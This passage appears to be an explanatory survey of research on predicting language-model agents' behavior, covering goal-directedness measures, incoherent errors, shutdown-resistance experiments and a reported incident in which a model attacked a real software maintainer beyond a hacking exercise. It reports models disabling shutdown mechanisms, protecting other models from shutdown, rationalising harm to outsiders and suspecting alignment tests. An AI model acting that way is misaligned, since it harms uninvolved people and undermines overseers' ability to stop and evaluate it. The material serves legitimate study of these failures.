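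Both accounts make the wrong prediction in the last row, at least for LLaMa-7B. The order of the balls gives an ideal predictor no information about the urn, and the order of labeled news articles gives it none about how to classify the next one. The Bayesian account could be defended on the grounds that order may often carry information in ordinary text, so a model trained on text should use it. But this defense predicts a particular effect of order only if someone can say what the model has learned about order.

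The Bayesian account is hard to apply to language models in general, mainly because nobody can list the tasks contained in a large part of the internet. Wurgaft and colleagues didn't need the model's weights, but they did need to know exactly which tasks it had trained on and what distribution those tasks came from. Someone predicting how a language model will respond to a set of examples can reasonably expect it to continue the pattern, but should try the examples in several orders before relying on the result.

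## Do goals predict what language-model agents do?

A language model becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model writes an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. The prompt usually states the agent's goal, so the obvious prediction is that the agent will do whatever best achieves it. Researchers have tested this prediction on tasks ranging from stacking blocks to hacking exercises.

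### Ability and effort

An agent that should build a tall tower and builds a short one may be bad at measuring blocks, or it may not have bothered to measure them properly. Maximum entropy goal-directedness would give it a low score either way. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues separate the two by estimating how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities:

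GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

R is the model's average performance on the task, R₀ is the average for random actions, and R_c is the best average that a model with the same abilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the model fully uses those abilities, and 0 means it does no better than random actions.

The tasks use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. In one task, it has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. To find R_c, the researchers had each model estimate a single block's height as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes the same errors and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair 17.5 cm. If the simulated builder averages 17 cm but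 the model's own towers average only 16 cm, the model's score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

In another task, the model divides blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version, it also has to build the towers while the software randomizes a fifth of its actions and sometimes interrupts it with Wikipedia text. The last task combines all of these with measuring.

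Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all much weaker than current ones. Most didn't fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and started building anyway. The larger tasks were also longer, but that didn't explain the drop in performance.

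Someone who assumed these models were trying to build the tallest tower would have wrongly predicted that they would take repeated measurements. The scores were more useful for prediction, because the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly in the same order when ranked by how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. So a model's effort on one task helps predict its effort on another. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

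A low score could also mean that the model has another goal. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, but developers may also have trained the model to give short answers and finish quickly. An experimenter could test this by making the model start again whenever its tower is too short. If its goal is to finish quickly, it should then measure more carefully. The method also assumes that models use their full ability on the small tasks. If they don't, R_c is too low and the score is too high.

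### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in a situation much like the cart's. The model reads a text map of a grid that has a goal square and may have walls, writes out some reasoning, and moves one square at a time. All its moves were optimal on grids without walls, but only 66.6% were optimal in dense mazes.

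The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes leave the task equally hard, so they shouldn't affect an agent that is simply heading for the goal, and they didn't significantly affect the model's performance. This is evidence against a table of stored moves, but a set of rules that treats all directions alike would produce the same result.

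In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. An agent optimizing only for reaching the goal should ignore the key, but the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key.

Fewer than 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal, so the goal still explains far more of the behavior than the key does. The key matters more when the goal doesn't favor one route over another. On grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Adding "and it is drawn to keys" to the description seems justified because it also predicts behavior on a different kind of grid.

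Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from text that keys bring progress in games, and that the prompt doesn't fully override this. If they are right, an object that does nothing should attract the model less when the prompt calls it a rock instead of a key. If the model is attracted to any unusual object, the name shouldn't matter.

### What the model's map predicts

An agent can also make a bad move because it is wrong about where things are. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. Their best probe identified the contents of about 70% to 75% of squares and, on average, placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the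 reconstructed one. The researchers take this as evidence that the model often pursues its goal using an inaccurate map of the grid.

That is possible, but 57.9% is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, so a map with random errors would also make some mistakes look right. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of the moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the reconstructed one. Comparing the reconstructed maps with randomly distorted ones would show how much the reconstructions explain.

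The probe's accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% to 60% after the model had written its reasoning. A probe trained to predict the model's next ten moves got the first one right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. But it was better at predicting the first five moves before the reasoning, when it got all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the activations seem to hold a rough long-range plan at first and then mostly the next step. The rest of the plan may be in the written reasoning, which the model can read back.

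The researchers also patched in activations from runs where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of move only when they patched every layer at once, at either the grid tokens or the token just before the move. Patching single layers where the probes had read the map had no effect, much as with Llama's rhymes.

### Wrong goals or no goal

When an agent fails, it may be competently pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be doing nothing consistent at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to measure which. They run a model on the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

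error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time.

Their coding tasks show what this share means. A test scores 1 if the model's program passes and 0 if it fails. If the model passes with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, which splits into a bias term of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Over many tests, error-incoherence is

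Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p),

which is the chance that a test the model has just failed would pass if it tried again.

Hägele and colleagues measured how incoherent the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family were on science questions, coding and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Because harder questions take longer, they also compared runs on the same question. Longer runs were again more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the latter result was less clear. They conclude that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

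*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post, argues that the share of a model's error due to variance is little evidence about its goals. For example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have almost entirely variance error, but that doesn't show it won't pursue goals its users oppose. The same measure would also rate a rock as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, a coauthor of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that we would be in a much better position if models had so little bias, and expects measurements of how errors change with scale to predict the behavior of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

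An average over ordinary questions can hide the failure people worry about. Suppose a model passes each of 999 tests 90% of the time and deliberately fails the 1,000th every time. Its error-incoherence is 0.89, compared with 0.90 without the sabotage. The measure can detect a wrong goal if the tests bring it out. For example, the maze network that chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of runs would score about 0.11.

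Agents can also pursue a goal consistently and still fail in different ways from run to run. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, so which blocks it misjudged depended on random measurement errors. Even if it skipped the extra measurements in every run, its towers would vary, and much of its error would count as incoherence. To detect the consistent habit, a tester would have to measure how much the number of measurements per block varies between runs, rather than how much the towers vary.

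### Why some models resist being shut down

Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, gave models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several of which sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. A model that cares only about the math problems would do this, because it can't finish them once the machine is off, so the behavior doesn't by itself show a desire to survive.

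Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tests these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment, with 1,000 runs in each situation.

| What the model is told | Complies immediately |
|---|---|
| The next request will shut down the machine | 7% |
| The same, with an earlier instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, but allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
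| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

The 7% is too high as a measure of resistance, because the researchers counted everything except asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including the model's attempts to save its answers. In every failed run of the second situation, the model wrote in its reasoning about completing the task or not losing its work.

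The last two rows are good evidence against a strong desire to survive. Such a desire should matter most when the model expects to be wiped, and it should still matter after the math is done, when a model that wants to finish the problems has no reason to resist. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in these situations is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of these three tests.

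Google DeepMind attributes the resistance to ambiguous instructions. A commenter on the post argues instead that the model reasoned that a shutdown would interfere with its goal, as people worried about AI have long predicted models would. On this view, a clearer instruction outweighs that reasoning in only one case, and developers can't write an instruction for every case. One of the researchers replied that resisting a shutdown to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the former is enough to explain the results.

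Both explanations say that the model was trying to finish the math problems and that a clear enough instruction stopped it. They differ on what the model would do when nobody has thought to give that instruction. To test this, researchers could train a goal into a model instead of writing it in the prompt, then ask the model to shut down before it has achieved the goal. If the instructions no longer conflict and the model still resists, ambiguous instructions can't be the reason.

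Neither explanation predicts how much the exact wording matters. Palisade also tried to make the priority clear but didn't eliminate the resistance, and its wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's when Google DeepMind tried it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Gemini also treated the shutdown message as possibly part of the puzzle in 89% of the failed runs in which it had an earlier instruction to allow a shutdown.

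Other experiments are consistent with several explanations. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human protectiveness, or might be generally averse to harming other agents. An experimenter could start to test these explanations by having the models decide whether to delete a valuable file that isn't an agent. If they protect the file as often as they protect other models, neither explanation is needed.

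### When the target is a real person

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas".

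This looks like a mistaken belief. If the model wanted to complete the exercise and thought the maintainer was part of it, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the run to just before the attack and replaced its history with a summary, as agent software routinely does in long runs. They then added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. The model continued from there, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model about its situation.

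With about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

So the mistaken belief doesn't explain the attacks in these runs. A better description is that the model pursues the task and mostly stops only when something explicitly forbids what it is doing. This also fits Gemini's behavior in the shutdown tests. The description is approximate, because 3 attacks in 25 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. The model may also have correctly suspected that its new surroundings were simulated, although the institute doesn't think this undermines its main findings.

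The result is also a reason for caution about studying what models want by asking them. Researchers can ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then check whether a single utility function fits its choices. No utility function fits a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But even perfectly consistent answers may not predict what the model does in the middle of a task. Six of the seven models in Järviniemi and colleagues' main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions was clear in only three of them when the question was just whether the maintainer was real, so it depends partly on the question's wording. Answers can also vary between runs. In an example from Hägele and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time to a question about being disconnected.

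### Motivated reasoning or a habit

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reaches whatever conclusion lets it complete the task acceptably. Terms like this are easy to apply to a model because people behave that way too, but this one is useful only if it predicts something that a plainer description doesn't.

Describing the model as pursuing a goal does predict that its errors will favor continuing the task. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers' projects also have. In 12% of answers, the model cited the date, 2026, which was the year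 of its release. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as it got further into the task, although it had found no good evidence for this.

However, the maintainer was real, so the only possible error was to call them simulated. The model may also have trained in so many simulated environments that it treats everything as simulated by habit, whether or not this helps it complete the task. An experimenter could test the two explanations with a task that the model is allowed to complete only if the other party is real, such as delivering a message to an actual customer. If the errors come from the goal of completing the task, the model should give bad arguments that the customer is real, whereas if they come from habit, it should still say that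 the customer is simulated.

### The same behavior for different reasons

The institute also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises to see how often they would attack a third party outside the exercise. The table shows how often each model attempted the final step of the attack and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted the final step | Main reason for not doing so |
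|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or outside the exercise |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

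GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but their written reasoning suggests that GPT-5.5 would attack more often if the attack were easier, while Opus 5.5 would not. Researchers could test this by removing the obstacles from the same 100 exercises. This would also test whether a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what determines its actions, helps predict them better than a record of its behavior alone.

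The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret, because those models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. In runs where a model suspects a test, it would behave the same way whether it always avoids harming outsiders or does so only when it thinks someone is checking. GPT-6 Astra's attacks may not show what it would do to a real target, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were made up.

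More realistic exercises would help with both problems if the researchers compared only runs where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. They could also look for activations that represent the suspicion, suppress them, and see whether Opus 5.5 still refuses to attack. A refusal then would be much better evidence that it will leave outsiders alone in ordinary use.
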